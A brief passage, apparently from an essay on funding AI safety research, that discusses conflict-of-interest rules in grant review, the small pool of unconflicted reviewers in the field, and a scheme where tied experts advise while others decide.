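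Grant review also needs rules on conflicts of interest. The US National Science Foundation generally bars people from reviewing proposals by anyone they have written a paper with in the past 48 months. A strict version of this rule would exclude many competent reviewers in AI safety. If 20 people can judge a proposal competently and the applicant has worked or lived with 12 of them, the funder has eight left, some of whom may be the applicant's rivals. The funder could let the other 12 give written advice, with their ties disclosed, and leave the decision to the eight. This works only if the eight don't depend on the same donor for their salaries. Formally separate roles can also be connected, as when an employee rents a room from the manager's partner and sees a coach the manager recommended.
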